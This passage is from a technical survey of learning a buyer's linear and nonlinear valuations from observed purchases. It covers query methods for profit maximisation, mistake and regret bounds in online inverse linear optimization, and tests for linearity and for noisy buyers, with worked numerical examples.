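These lists are enough because the merchant can turn the best prices into one of them, without losing profit, by raising the prices of goods the buyer purchases. Each price can rise as long as it stays within the cap and the good still gives her at least as much value per unit of money as the best good she leaves out. Her money then buys less, so the merchant supplies less for the same revenue. For each of the $n$ lists, the merchant works out which of the tied goods would be most profitable to sell her, starting with those that cost least to supply per unit of price. Tiny discounts then make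 her choose those goods. Finding the best list this way takes on the order of $n^2\log n$ steps.

If the merchant misjudged the ratio slightly and charged 0.76 for B instead of slightly less than 0.75, the buyer would put A ahead of B. She would buy C, all of A and only about a sixth of B, and the profit would drop from about 1 to about 0.58. Because of such jumps, the merchant can't rely on small improvements to reach the best prices. *Social welfare and profit maximization from revealed preferences* (2017) describes profit maximisation as essentially non-convex for this kind of observer. It gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds on the number of price lists the merchant must try when the buyer's valuation and the merchant's costs are both separable, meaning that each is a sum of amounts for the individual goods.

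While measuring the ratios, the merchant loses at most $n$ in profit a day, because supplying a unit of any good costs at most 1. If the buyer doesn't change her purchases to mislead the merchant, the average daily profit over $T$ days falls short of the best possible by an amount of order $n^2\log(1/g)/T$, which shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows.

### Learning from comparisons alone

Barat and colleagues keep the price cap and the fixed budget, but their observer learns only which of two price lists led the buyer to purchase more units in total, or that the totals were equal. They see this as a model of surveys in which people repeatedly choose between alternatives at different prices.

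The observer can still find out what she is buying by offering small discounts. The table shows what happens when she has 1.5 to spend and all other goods cost 1.

| Discount | Basket | Total units |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |
| A at 0.9 | (1, 0.6, 0) | 1.6 |
| B at 0.9 | (1, 0.556, 0) | 1.556 |
| C at 0.9 | (1, 0.5, 0) | 1.5 |

The observer doesn't see these totals, but can compare any two of them. The discount on C changes nothing, so the buyer isn't buying C. The discount on A raises the total more than the discount on B does, because she buys a whole unit of A but only half a unit of B and so saves twice as much. The observer concludes that she buys A in full and B is the marginal good.

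The observer measures C against B much as Amin and colleagues do, by lowering the price of C until the buyer's purchase is no longer the same size as when everything cost 1. Barat and colleagues choose the size of the price steps at random, so two different baskets almost never have the same total by coincidence.

Measuring A is harder because the observer can't see it drop from a whole unit to part of one. Barat and colleagues solve this with price lists that charge 1 for every unmeasured good and price the measured goods roughly in proportion to value. Tiny price differences put one measured good, the test good, just behind some of the measured goods and just ahead of the rest. The observer puts just enough goods ahead of it that they and the unmeasured goods together use up the budget, so the buyer reaches the test good only if at least one unmeasured good has fallen behind it. To find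 out whether she has, the observer discounts the test good slightly and checks whether the size of her purchase changes.

In the example, C is the test good and B ranks just ahead of it. Suppose B costs about 0.8 and C about 0.4. Both give the buyer about 7.5 units of value per unit of money, less than the 8 she gets from A. She buys A and runs out of money partway through B, so a tiny discount on C has no effect. At prices of about 0.7 and 0.35, B and C both rank ahead of A. She buys both and spends the rest on A, so a discount on C lets her buy more. A binary search between these prices finds that B and C move ahead of A at 0.75 and 0.375, which gives the ratios of their values to A's.

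When several goods are still unmeasured, the search gives the ratio for the least valuable of them without showing which good it is. The observer has to test the candidates one by one. At prices of 1, the buyer takes at most $B$ goods in full, so there are at most $B$ rounds with at most $B$ candidates each. The whole method therefore takes on the order of

$$n\log\frac1g + B^2$$

comparisons. The same number is enough to find prices that maximise profit.

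This search is the reason for the limit on the budget described earlier. When the measured goods have just overtaken an unmeasured one, each of them costs roughly its value divided by that of the unmeasured good. This is at least $v_{\min}/v_{\max}$, the buyer's lowest value divided by her highest. The other $n-1$ goods together therefore cost at least about $(n-1)v_{\min}/v_{\max}$. If her budget is below this, her money runs out before she reaches the unmeasured good, and the observer can detect the change. Barat and colleagues require

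$$B \le (n-1)\left(\frac{v_{\min}}{v_{\max}} - \frac{g^2}{n^2}\right),$$

where the small second term allows for the tiny price differences. In the example, the limit is just under 0.75. The method still worked with a budget of 1.5 because A was the only unmeasured good, so the observer didn't have to work out which good the ratio belonged to.

### How few comparisons could be enough

Each comparison has three possible answers, so $q$ comparisons can distinguish at most $3^q$ buyers. Suppose there are ten goods, the most valuable is worth 1, and the other nine have different values that are multiples of 0.001. There are nearly $10^{27}$ possible lists of values, so any method that always succeeds needs at least 57 comparisons for some buyers. In general, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to $n\log(1/g)$.

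Barat and colleagues prove that this is also true of methods that use randomness and fail up to a third of the time. In their proof, a sender encodes a long string of bits in the buyer's values and sends little more than the answers to the comparisons. The receiver could run the method on those answers, recover the values and read off any bit of the string. If a few comparisons were enough, the message would be short, but a known result on communication rules out such a short message.

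The lower bound matches the method's order of growth when $B^2$ is no larger than $n\log(1/g)$. For larger budgets, the two differ by at most about a factor of $n/\log n$. The lower bound applies to any observer who receives only a fixed number of bits per visit, whatever those bits reveal about the purchase.

An observer who sees the whole basket can learn much more from each purchase than the single yes-or-no answer used in a binary search. With at most one marginal good, ten goods can fall into the three tiers in 6,144 ways, so counting the possible outcomes doesn't by itself rule out a method that needs only eight purchases. Measuring the nine ratios one at a time by binary search takes about 270.

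## Predicting when prices follow no pattern

When an opponent picks the prices to mislead the observer, as in the franchise owner's worst case, a low error rate so far does not guarantee a low error rate later. Amin and colleagues show that the observer can still limit the total number of wrong predictions if the buyer's values are multiples of a known grid step $g$.

We again assume that the prices never create an exact tie, since an opponent could otherwise post one every day.

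### Drawing a guess at random

The observer keeps the set of all lists of values that are at most 1 and fit the purchases so far. Each day the observer draws one list from this set uniformly at random and predicts the basket that is best under that list. After the purchase, the observer removes every list that would have led to a basket different from the one bought.

In the earlier example, the three purchases from Monday to Wednesday don't determine what the buyer will choose on a day with prices of 2.5, 2 and 2 and a budget of 3. In 40% of the remaining set, by volume, a unit of A is worth more than 1.25 units of B. If the observer draws a list from this part, they predict $(1, 0.25, 0)$, which is what the buyer chooses. If they draw from the other 60%, they predict $(0.4, 1, 0)$. So the observer is wrong with probability 0.6, and the purchase rules out that 60% of the set. On a day when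 all the remaining lists agree, the observer can't be wrong, and the purchase rules out nothing.

This makes it possible to charge mistakes to volume. If $V_t$ is the volume of the set before day $t$'s purchase, the probability of a mistake on day $t$ is

$$1 - \frac{V_{t+1}}{V_t} \le \ln\frac{V_t}{V_{t+1}}.$$

When we sum over the days, the logarithms telescope, so the expected number of mistakes is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the starting volume to the final volume. This bound doesn't depend on the prices. Seeing all the earlier draws doesn't help an opponent, because the observer makes a new draw after the prices arrive.

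### Where the grid comes in

The proof must still show that the volume can't shrink forever. Amin and colleagues have the observer fix a good's value once the set is narrower than half a grid step in that direction, then start again with one fewer unknown. In the proof as printed, the observer never reaches this step, because purchases bound only the ratios between values. If a list is in the set, halving every value in it gives another list in the set, so each value can still lie anywhere from 0 up to at least its true size. The argument works if the observer fixes ratios instead of values.

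Suppose every value is a multiple of $g$ between $g$ and 1. Every ratio of values then lies between $g$ and $1/g$. The observer starts with these bounds and chains the bounds after each purchase. Once only one ratio of grid values fits between $L_{ij}$ and $U_{ij}$, the observer knows $v_i/v_j$ exactly. The value of good $i$ is then a known multiple of the value of good $j$, so the observer restarts with one fewer unknown. After $n-1$ such steps, the observer knows every ratio.

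Between mergers, at least two grid ratios fit each pair's range. Two different grid ratios differ by a factor of at least $1+g^2$, so $U_{ij}/L_{ij} \ge 1+g^2$ for every pair. The chained lower bounds around any cycle of goods therefore multiply to at most $1/(1+g^2)$. The observer could raise every lower bound by a factor of $(1+g^2)^{1/n}$ without making any cycle contradictory, so by the cycle test some list of values fits these tighter bounds. We can move each value in that list up or down by a factor of up to $(1+g^2)^{1/(2n)}$ without breaking an original bound. These lists fill a box with sides of length at least $g^3/(2n)$, so the set of lists that fit the original bounds has volume at least $(g^3/(2n))^n$.

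The observer therefore expects at most $n\ln(2n/g^3)$ mistakes between one merger and the next, plus at most one on the day of the merger itself. In total,

$$\text{expected mistakes} \le (n-1)\left(1 + n\ln\frac{2n}{g^3}\right).$$

Unless there are far more goods than grid values, this is of order $n^2\log(1/g)$, the bound that Amin and colleagues state. For ten goods and a grid step of 0.001, it comes to about 2,140 mistakes, however long the shop stays open. Luck in the draws matters little because, according to Amin and colleagues, allowing for a failure probability of $\delta$ adds only a term of order $n\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)\log(1/g)}$.

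An observer with unlimited computing power could do much better. There are $(1/g)^n$ lists of grid values, and the observer could predict the basket supported by the most lists still possible. After a wrong prediction, at most half the lists survive, because the real basket had no more support than the predicted one. That allows at most $n\log_2(1/g)$ mistakes, or 99 in the same example. This is the halving algorithm, which Amin and colleagues took as their model and credit to Littlestone. But ten goods already give $10^{30}$ lists to count, whereas a random walk can draw a point from a convex set in polynomial time. A method that uses such a walk can actually run, but its mistake bound has an extra factor of $n$.

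### Mistakes without end

If the values can be any numbers, no method can limit the number of mistakes, even with two goods. Suppose the buyer values a unit of A at 8 and a unit of B at 6, and has 1 to spend. B costs 1, and all goods other than A and B are far too expensive. The observer knows that a unit of A is worth between 1 and 2 units of B, and always guesses the middle of the remaining range. An opponent who knows the true ratio of the values, about 1.333, sets a price for A between that ratio and the guess.

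| Range for $v_A/v_B$ | Guess | Price of A | Prediction | She buys | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | A | B | 0.286 |
| 1 to 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | B | A | 0.154 |
| 1.3 to 1.4 | 1.35 | 1.34 | A | B | 0.030 |
| 1.3 to 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.33 | B | A | 0.015 |
| 1.33 to 1.34 | 1.335 | 1.334 | A | B | 0.003 |

The opponent can continue like this forever, because there is always another price between two different numbers. Suppose the true ratio is drawn at random between 1 and 2, and the shop always prices A in the middle of the remaining range. The buyer's choice is then as unpredictable as a coin toss, so any observer, however clever, is wrong on half the days on average. If the possible ratios lie on a grid, the process ends because the range eventually contains only one of them.

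The last column of the table shows why the total loss can stay small even if the mistakes never end. An observer who guesses the middle of the range can be wrong only if the price lies between her guess and the true ratio, so each mistake at least halves the range. The loss from a mistake, measured in units of B, is at most the width of the range that remains. It is therefore at most a half for the first mistake, a quarter for the second, and so on, so the total loss is less than one unit of B however many mistakes she makes.

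### Mistakes against regret

Regret is therefore the less strict measure. On the day with prices of 2.5, 2 and 2, the baskets $(1, 0.25, 0)$ and $(0.4, 1, 0)$ differ a lot but are worth 9.5 and 9.2 to her, so predicting the second when she buys the first adds only 0.3 to the regret.

The right measure depends on who is harmed by a wrong prediction. If a shopping service fills the buyer's basket for her, she loses about 3% of the value that day and may not notice. The franchise owner who stocked the shop for $(0.4, 1, 0)$ has 0.6 of a unit too little of A and 0.75 of a unit too much of B, even though she was nearly indifferent between the two baskets. A guarantee of low regret therefore does little to ensure that his stock will match her purchases.

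### The buyer as a case of online inverse optimization

Most of the recent progress on regret comes from online inverse linear optimization, the version of inverse linear optimization in which choices arrive one at a time. On each day $t$ a set of options $X_t$ arrives, the learner recommends one of them, $\hat x_t$, and then sees the option $x_t$ that is best under a hidden list of values $v$. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, give the example of a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient and then sees what the senior physician chooses. For our buyer, $X_t$ is the set of baskets she can afford. The regret after $T$ days is

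$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^T v\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t).$$

Suppose the learner holds a guess $\hat v_t$ and recommends the best option under it. Then $\hat x_t$ is worth at least as much as $x_t$ under the guess, so $\hat v_t\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t) \le 0$. Subtracting this from the day's regret gives

$$(v - \hat v_t)\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t) \ge v\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t) \ge 0.$$

The learner can compute $x_t - \hat x_t$ without knowing $v$, and this inequality shows that a small enough step in that direction brings the guess closer to $v$ whenever $\hat x_t$ is worth less to the buyer than $x_t$.

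The methods that Bärmann and colleagues introduced in 2017 include the simplest use of this fact. After each day the learner adds $\eta(x_t - \hat x_t)$ to the guess, where $\eta$ is a fixed step size. If a guess of 6, 6 and 2 leads to $(0.4, 1, 0)$ when the buyer chooses $(1, 0.25, 0)$, a step with $\eta = 1$ changes it to 6.6, 5.25 and 2, which would have predicted her basket correctly. To bound the regret, we follow the squared distance from the guess to $v$:

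$$\|\hat v_{t+1} - v\|^2 \le \|\hat v_t - v\|^2 - 2\eta\, v\cdot(x_t - \hat x_t) + \eta^2\|x_t - \hat x_t\|^2.$$

Papers in this area usually assume that $v$ and all the options have length at most 1. If the guess starts at zero, its squared distance from $v$ starts at no more than 1, and each day adds at most $4\eta^2$. Since the squared distance can't fall below zero, $R_T \le 1/(2\eta) + 2\eta T$. With the best choice of $\eta$, this bound is $2\sqrt T$.

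### From √T to √n

In 2021 Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the bound to order $n\log T$. Their learner keeps a slightly enlarged region of possible values and guesses its centre of gravity. Any cut through the centre of gravity of a convex region removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, about 37%, and losses below $1/T$ a day are too small to matter. So the volume only has to shrink by a factor of about $T^n$, which takes on the order of $n\log T$ cuts. Finding the centre takes longer as the record grows. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, estimate that it takes at least on the order of $n^5T^3$ steps a day.

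Sakaue and colleagues reached the same regret with a method whose daily computation does not grow with $T$. It replaces the region with a single guess and an $n \times n$ matrix that records how much past choices have revealed in each direction. It moves the guess further in directions it has barely explored than in familiar ones. The regret still grows with the logarithm of $T$ because the proof measures progress by the logarithm of the matrix's determinant, which can grow without limit.

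Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret*, removed the logarithm. (Dewasurendra had done so shortly before, with a method that needs about $T^n$ tests a day.) Let $H_t$ be the matrix, which starts as the identity, and let $s_t$ be the length of the day's direction as measured by $H_t^{-1}$, so that $s_t$ is small in familiar directions. Each day Cai and colleagues divide the addition to the matrix by $s_t$ and multiply it by a constant $\tau$. They then follow the trace of $H_t^{-1/2}$. This starts at $n$, never falls below zero and drops by at least $\tau s_t^2/4$ a day, so

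$$\sum_t s_t^2 \le \frac{4n}{\tau}$$

however long the learner continues. With a step size of $\alpha$, the regret is then at most of order $1/\alpha + 4\alpha n/\tau$. Every addition to the matrix also magnifies the measured distance between the guess and the true values, which forces $\tau$ down to order $1/n$. The best $\alpha$ is then of order $1/n$ too, and the regret is of order $n$. Cogentic, an AI system for mathematical research, found this proof from a single prompt.

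In September 2026, Sakaue reached order $\sqrt n$ with a learner that does not guess the buyer's values. It compares the available options in pairs, at many levels of accuracy, and chooses a probability distribution over them that no single option beats in these comparisons. But the number of optimisation problems it may have to solve each day grows like $(nT)^{O(n)}$.

A month later, Gupta and colleagues settled the question Sakaue had left open by finding a fast method with regret of the same order. They return to the matrix, but cancel an addition once the guess has moved far enough from where it was when they made that addition. Old additions then stop inflating the distance, so the learner can make much larger ones. The squared steps that remain in the bound total only order $n$, and a step size of order $1/\sqrt n$ gives regret below $13\sqrt n$. The method is deterministic and runs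 in polynomial time.

| Method | Regret after $T$ days, up to constants | Daily work besides finding the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed steps (Bärmann and colleagues) | $\sqrt T$ | $n$ |
| Centre of gravity (Gollapudi and colleagues) | $n\log T$ | at least about $n^5T^3$ |
| Matrix of past choices (Sakaue and colleagues) | $n\log T$ | $n^2$ and a projection |
| Rescaled additions (Cai and colleagues) | $n$ | $n^2$ |
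| Lottery over options (Sakaue) | $\sqrt n$ | no polynomial bound |
| Cancelled additions (Gupta and colleagues) | $\sqrt n$ | $n^2\log T$ on average |

No method can improve on $\sqrt n$ by more than a constant factor. In the standard proof, the learner chooses each day between the two ends of a line segment in a new direction. Sakaue and colleagues left open whether sets with volume in every direction, as budget sets have, could be equally hard. An example with pairs of goods shows that budget sets can be. The goods are divided into $n/2$ pairs, and a coin toss decides which good in each pair is worth $1/\sqrt n$ and which is worth half that. Each day, both goods in a new pair cost 1 per unit, all other goods cost 10, and the buyer has 1 to spend. She buys the more valuable good in the pair, which reveals nothing about the other pairs. Any learner loses at least $1/(4\sqrt n)$ a day on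 average, or $\sqrt n/8$ over the $n/2$ days.

### Converting the bounds to baskets

A basket with one unit of every good has length $\sqrt n$, not 1, so these bounds need rescaling before they apply to the buyer. Two baskets can be up to $\sqrt n$ apart. The proof by Gupta and colleagues bounds the regret by $\tfrac{51}{8}\sqrt n$ times the largest such distance times the length of $v$, or about $6.4\,n\|v\|$. This upper bound is again of order $n$, while the example with pairs of goods still gives a lower bound of only order $\sqrt n$, so the two bounds no longer match for large baskets.

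For values of 8, 6 and 3, the ceiling is about 200, nearly 12 times what everything in the shop is worth to the buyer. With so few goods, the guarantee is useful mainly because the ceiling never grows. Small budgets lower the ceiling. Since no quantity exceeds 1, a basket with $k$ units in total has length at most $\sqrt k$, and if the buyer can never afford more than $k$ units, any two of her baskets are at most $\sqrt{2k}$ apart.

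How we fix the scale of the values also matters. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization* (Sakaue, 2026) adapts the method of cancelled additions to other sets of possible values. If the values sum to 1, so that the whole shop is worth 1, the regret is at most of order $\log n$ times the largest distance between baskets, which gives $\sqrt n\log n$ for the buyer. With a hundred equally valuable goods, the list of values then has length 0.1, and the earlier bound gives about 64, which is also 64 times the worth of the whole shop.

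### When the mistakes do stop

The number of mistakes can be infinite even when the total regret is finite, as the table of forced mistakes shows. To guarantee that the mistakes stop, we have to restrict the options.

Kitaoka (2026) proves such a guarantee in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* when every option is a list of whole numbers within fixed limits and each day has a single best option. A shop that sells only whole units qualifies. There, the difference between two baskets is a list of $-1$s, 0s and 1s, and only $3^n$ such lists exist for $n$ goods. When a prediction is wrong, the learner's guess has misjudged whether one of these differences was worth having. The purchase shows the correct judgment, and the learner will never misjudge that difference again if its guess always ranks each past purchase strictly above the other baskets available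 that day. Judging a difference also judges its opposite, so the learner makes at most $(3^n-1)/2$ mistakes, which is 13 for three goods and 29,524 for ten.

Kitaoka's methods change the guess only after a mistake, and they have finite bounds without storing the whole record. His bound on the number of mistakes is also exponential in $n$, but his regret bound is polynomial, of order $n^{2.5}\log n$ when there is one whole unit of each good and the values sum to 1. If the methods made as many mistakes as the first bound allows, most of those mistakes would therefore have to add little regret.

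Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, show that the learner can make far fewer mistakes under a stronger condition called M-convexity. Roughly, this means that one can move between any two options by exchanging single units without leaving the set. A choice is then best exactly when no permitted exchange improves it, so only the order of the values matters. There are $n!$ possible orders, and each fills an equal share of the cube of possible values. If the learner guesses the centre of gravity of the values still possible, each mistake removes at least 37% of the remaining volume, which can't fall below one share, or $1/n!$ of the cube. For ten goods, that allows at most 32 mistakes.

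A budget set meets this condition if all goods cost the same and the buyer can afford exactly $m$ whole units, because she then takes the $m$ goods she values most. The condition generally fails when prices are unequal, because swapping a unit of B for a unit of A changes the basket's cost.

Divisible goods don't meet Kitaoka's condition either. The quantity of the marginal good depends on the prices, so if prices can be any numbers, there are infinitely many possible differences between baskets. But real prices come in whole cents. If no price exceeds $P$ cents, a pair of goods can have at most $P^2$ price ratios. The observer can be wrong about the pair only when their price ratio lies strictly inside the range for the ratio of their values, and a purchase that reveals the error makes that price ratio an endpoint of the range. An observer who keeps every guess strictly inside the ranges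 therefore eventually stops making mistakes, even if the buyer's values don't lie on a grid.

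## Buyers who are not linear, make errors or hide their tastes

The methods so far assume that the buyer has a fixed value per unit of each good, never makes a mistake, and doesn't mind what her purchases reveal. An observer can check the first assumption by looking at the baskets she buys.

### A test for linearity

The conditions that Balcan and colleagues list imply that a linear buyer can buy fractional amounts of two goods only if the ratio of the goods' values equals the ratio of their prices.

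Suppose a buyer takes half of A and half of B when they cost 4 and 2. If her valuation is linear, a unit of A is worth exactly 2 units of B to her. If she again buys part of each when they cost 3 and 2, a unit of A must be worth exactly 1.5 units of B, which contradicts the first purchase. A linear buyer could make one such purchase if the price ratio happened to equal the ratio of her values, but she couldn't make two at different price ratios. An observer who sees both purchases therefore knows that her valuation can't be linear, without estimating any values.

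Passing the partial-purchase test is weaker evidence than failing it. The buyer who once spent 4 on a single unit of A passed, because she bought no good in part, but that purchase and an earlier one together failed the cycle test. The partial-purchase test is also uninformative when a shop sells only whole units.

Budget experiments suggest that exactly linear choosers are a minority. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and an anonymous partner. The two goods were the student's own payoff and the partner's, and their relative price changed from one choice to the next. Students could buy more than one unit of each good, so a linear chooser would have given every token to one person, unless a token was worth the same to the chooser either way. About 6% of the students treated the payoffs as perfect substitutes, always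 giving the tokens to whoever gained more from them. About 23% kept everything, which is also linear, with a value of zero on the partner's payoff. About 14% equalised the two payoffs, which no linear valuation explains when prices vary.

The rest fitted no pattern exactly. When Andreoni and Miller assigned each of them to the nearest of the three patterns, the share of subjects classed as perfect substitutes rose to about 22%, but that figure includes people who only roughly behaved this way. *Individual Preferences for Giving* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2007) reports a similar experiment with many more choices per person. About a quarter of its subjects kept everything, and very few maximised the total payoff. These shares come from decisions about giving money away, so they don't carry over to grocery shopping, but they show that an observer should test for linearity before relying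 on it.

### When each extra bit is worth less

A buyer may split her money between goods because each additional unit of a good is worth less to her than the one before. Zadimoghaddam and Roth model this with a separable valuation. A basket's value is still a sum over goods, $\sum_i v_i(x_i)$, but each $v_i$ is now a curve that flattens as the quantity $x_i$ grows. Its slope $v_i'(x_i)$ is the marginal value of good $i$, which is the value per unit of a small additional amount.

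Moving a small sum of money between two goods gives the same inference rule as before, with marginal values in place of values:

$$\text{if } x_i > 0 \text{ and } x_j < 1, \text{ then } \frac{v_i'(x_i)}{v_j'(x_j)} \ge \frac{p_i}{p_j}.$$

Suppose the marginal value of A is $12 - 8x_A$ and that of B is $6 - 2x_B$. At prices of 2 and 1, a buyer with 1.2 to spend takes 0.3 of a unit of A and 0.6 of a unit of B. At those amounts, the marginal values are 9.6 and 4.8, so each good gives her 4.8 units of value per unit of money at the margin.

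The observer can't keep a bound for every quantity, so Zadimoghaddam and Roth use a grid of quantities $0, 1/k, 2/k, \dots, 1$. Marginal values fall as quantities rise, so the marginal value of A is at least 9.6 at the grid point below 0.3, and that of B is at most 4.8 at the grid point above 0.6. With a grid of quarters, the observer can infer from the purchase that $v_A'(0.25)/v_B'(0.75) \ge 2$. The true ratio is about 2.22. Rounding the quantities the other way gives $v_A'(0.5)/v_B'(0.5) \le 2$, where the true ratio is 1.6.

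The observer now has to keep track of $N = n(k+2)$ unknowns instead of $n$, and the number of purchases that Zadimoghaddam and Roth prove sufficient grows to order $N^2\ln(N^2/\delta)/\delta$. The grid must be finer if marginal values can fall quickly. Their condition is

$$k \ge \frac{2Q}{\varepsilon}\,\max_j \frac{B}{p_j},$$

where $Q$ is the fastest rate at which any marginal value can fall and $\varepsilon$ is the error they allow in the predicted basket. Take ten goods, a scale on which no basket is worth more than 1, $Q = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a budget that could pay for at most two units of the cheapest good. Then $k = 40$ and $N = 420$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 53 million purchases, against 15,200 for a linear buyer. The guarantee is also looser, because the predicted basket only has to come close to the best one.

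Balcan and colleagues need far fewer purchases because they assume that each curve consists of straight segments. Suppose A is worth 8 per unit for the first half unit and 4 per unit for the second. The two halves then behave like separate goods with the same price, and the buyer always takes the more valuable half first. If each good has $s$ segments of known length, we can treat her as a linear buyer of $sn$ goods, and the number of purchases needed is of order

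$$\frac{sn\log(1/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For ten goods with four segments each and an error rate and failure probability of 5%, this gives about 2,460 purchases instead of 660, ignoring constants.

This buyer can buy fractions of several goods, but all but one of her quantities must be at the end of a segment. If she keeps buying exactly half a unit of A while prices vary, A's marginal value probably drops at that quantity.

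An observer who chooses prices and budgets can also measure the lengths of the segments. Suppose A and B both cost 4 per unit, B is worth 6 per unit, and everything else is too expensive. The buyer gets 2 units of value per unit of money from the first half of A, 1.5 from B and 1 from the second half of A. With a budget of up to 2 she buys only A, and with a larger budget she also buys some of B. A binary search on the budget finds that the first segment costs 2, so it is half a unit long. The observer then searches for the marginal value of the next segment. Learning all the values and lengths this way takes on the order of $ns\ell$ purchases, where $\ell$ is again the number of binary digits in each value or length.

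### Buyers who are easier to learn

Some buyers who are further from linear reveal more per purchase. If a buyer wants some of everything, we can measure her tastes from the amounts she buys, whereas the amount a linear buyer gets of the marginal good depends only on how much money she had left.

Balcan and colleagues study two such families. A Leontief buyer wants goods in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A buyer with constant elasticity of substitution (CES) values a basket at $\left(\sum_i a_i x_i^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$ for some $\rho < 1$, and buys some of every good with nonzero weight $a_i$.

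| Buyer | What her baskets look like | Purchases needed at chosen prices |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | at most one good in part, without ties | order $n\ell$ |
| Piecewise linear | at most one quantity not at the end of a segment | order $ns\ell$ |
| CES | some of every good | 2 |
| Leontief | the same proportions at any prices | 1 |

For a CES buyer who finishes none of the goods, the amounts satisfy

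$$\frac{a_i}{a_j} = \frac{p_i}{p_j}\left(\frac{x_i}{x_j}\right)^{1-\rho}.$$

Suppose the buyer buys a quarter as much B as A when their prices are equal, and a sixteenth as much when B costs twice as much. The formula must give the same $a_B/a_A$ both times, so $(1/4)^{1-\rho} = 2\,(1/16)^{1-\rho}$. This gives $\rho = 1/2$ and $a_B/a_A = 1/2$. With more goods, the same two purchases give the other ratios too. But the observer has to know that the buyer has CES utility and has to see exact quantities, and both are demanding requirements.

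### What one mistake does

A single mistake by a linear buyer can leave the observer with no values that fit all her purchases. Suppose that on Thursday the prices are 3.4, 2 and 2, and the buyer spends her budget of 2 on about 0.59 of a unit of A, when a whole unit of B would have been better. The observer infers that $v_A/v_B \ge 1.7$, but the buyer's purchases from Monday to Wednesday put the ratio at no more than 1.5. The all-pairs algorithm therefore has no values to choose from, and observing more purchases can't fix this.

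A smaller mistake may mislead the observer without being noticed. If A had cost 2.8 on Thursday, the same wrong choice would have raised the lower bound only to 1.4. The record would still look consistent, but the observer would have ruled out the true ratio of about 1.33.

Mistakes like these are hard to avoid in a long record. If 5% of purchases are mistakes, the chance that a hundred purchases include none is about 0.6%.

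### Fitting most of the purchases

Agnostic learning drops the assumption that any linear valuation fits the whole record. Suppose the best linear valuation predicts the wrong basket on a share $\eta$ of days. The observer then looks for values that are wrong on at most a share $\eta + \varepsilon$. Balcan and colleagues show that their compression argument extends to this case, with a number of purchases of order

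$$\frac{n\log(n/\varepsilon) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

(The printed formula has $1/\delta$ where the standard argument gives $\log(1/\delta)$.) For ten goods and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the bound with the logarithm is about 22,400 purchases, compared with 660 for a buyer who makes no mistakes. The $\varepsilon$ is squared because a single wrong prediction no longer rules out a guess. The observer must instead distinguish values that give wrong predictions on 10% of days from values that do so on 15%.

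The obvious method is to pick the values that fit the most purchases, but with a short record, different values can tie. Of the purchases from Monday to Thursday, values of 8, 6 and 3 fit all but Thursday's, and values of 9, 5 and 4 fit all but Wednesday's, so the observer can't tell on which day the buyer made a mistake. If she later buys B rather than A when A costs 1.6 times as much as B, the first list fits four of the five purchases and the second fits only three.

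*Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference* (Birge, Li and Sun, 2022) analyses this method when most purchases come from one list of values and a share $\eta$ come from arbitrary other values. The number of purchases that fit the guess changes in jumps, so the observer can't improve the guess by following a slope. Birge, Li and Sun instead use simulated annealing, which tries random changes to the guess and accepts fewer changes for the worse as the search goes on.

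They prove that the chosen values explain a new purchase with probability at least $1 - \eta$ minus terms that shrink like $1/T^{1/4}$, up to a logarithmic factor, as the number of purchases $T$ grows. This guarantee is very weak in practice. With ten goods, one of the terms is at least $200\ln T/T^{1/4}$, which stays above 1 until the record contains more than $10^{15}$ purchases.

Simulations by Birge and colleagues are more encouraging when there are few goods. With 10% of purchases corrupted and prices drawn uniformly, the estimated values explained new purchases 96% as often as the true values did for ten goods, but only 56% as often for 25 goods. They attribute the drop to running the search for only 1,000 steps, though they suspect the problem is also inherently hard with many goods. An observer who controls the prices could avoid this by studying a few goods at a time.

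### Tastes that vary from purchase to purchase

Purchases can contradict each other even when the buyer makes no mistakes. If the buyer is a household whose members take turns to shop, each purchase may be the best choice under slightly different values. Birge and colleagues model this by drawing a new list of values for each purchase from a bell-shaped distribution around an average direction. The observer then has to learn both the average direction and the spread.

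A buyer with fixed values switches from A to B at one price ratio. For a buyer whose values vary from day to day, the share of days on which she ranks A first falls gradually as A gets more expensive, and the rate of the fall shows how much her values vary.

For any proposed average and spread, the probability of an observed basket is the chance of drawing values that make that basket the best choice. No simple formula gives this probability, so Birge and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They then draw averages and spreads at random, favouring those that make the recorded purchases likely. The error shrinks like $n\log T/\sqrt T$, provided that different averages and spreads produce measurably different purchases. If the shop never changed its relative prices, for example, quite different distributions of values could lead to the same baskets.

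### Regret when the buyer errs

If the observer only wants to recommend good baskets, small mistakes by the buyer need not matter much. On Thursday she bought a basket worth 4.7 instead of 6, so she lost about 1.3. Let $\Delta_T$ be the total she loses this way over $T$ days. Sakaue and colleagues give a method whose regret is of order

$$n\ln T + \sqrt{\Delta_T\, n\ln T},$$

with values and baskets again scaled to length at most 1. Regret here compares the recommendations with what she actually bought. A comparison with her best baskets would be hopeless in general, because a buyer who always left with an empty basket would reveal nothing about her values.

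The square root matters if she keeps making small mistakes. If she loses 0.01 a day for a million days and there are ten goods, $\Delta_T$ is 10,000, but the second term is only about 1,200. The observer doesn't need to know $\Delta_T$ in advance, because the method runs about $\ln T$ copies of the earlier matrix method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that do well.

Cai and colleagues remove the dependence on $T$. Their proof requires only that the buyer's basket be worth at least as much to her as the recommended one, so it still holds when she meets this condition but fails to choose the best basket. The same is true of the method by Gupta and colleagues, whose regret is of order $\sqrt n$.

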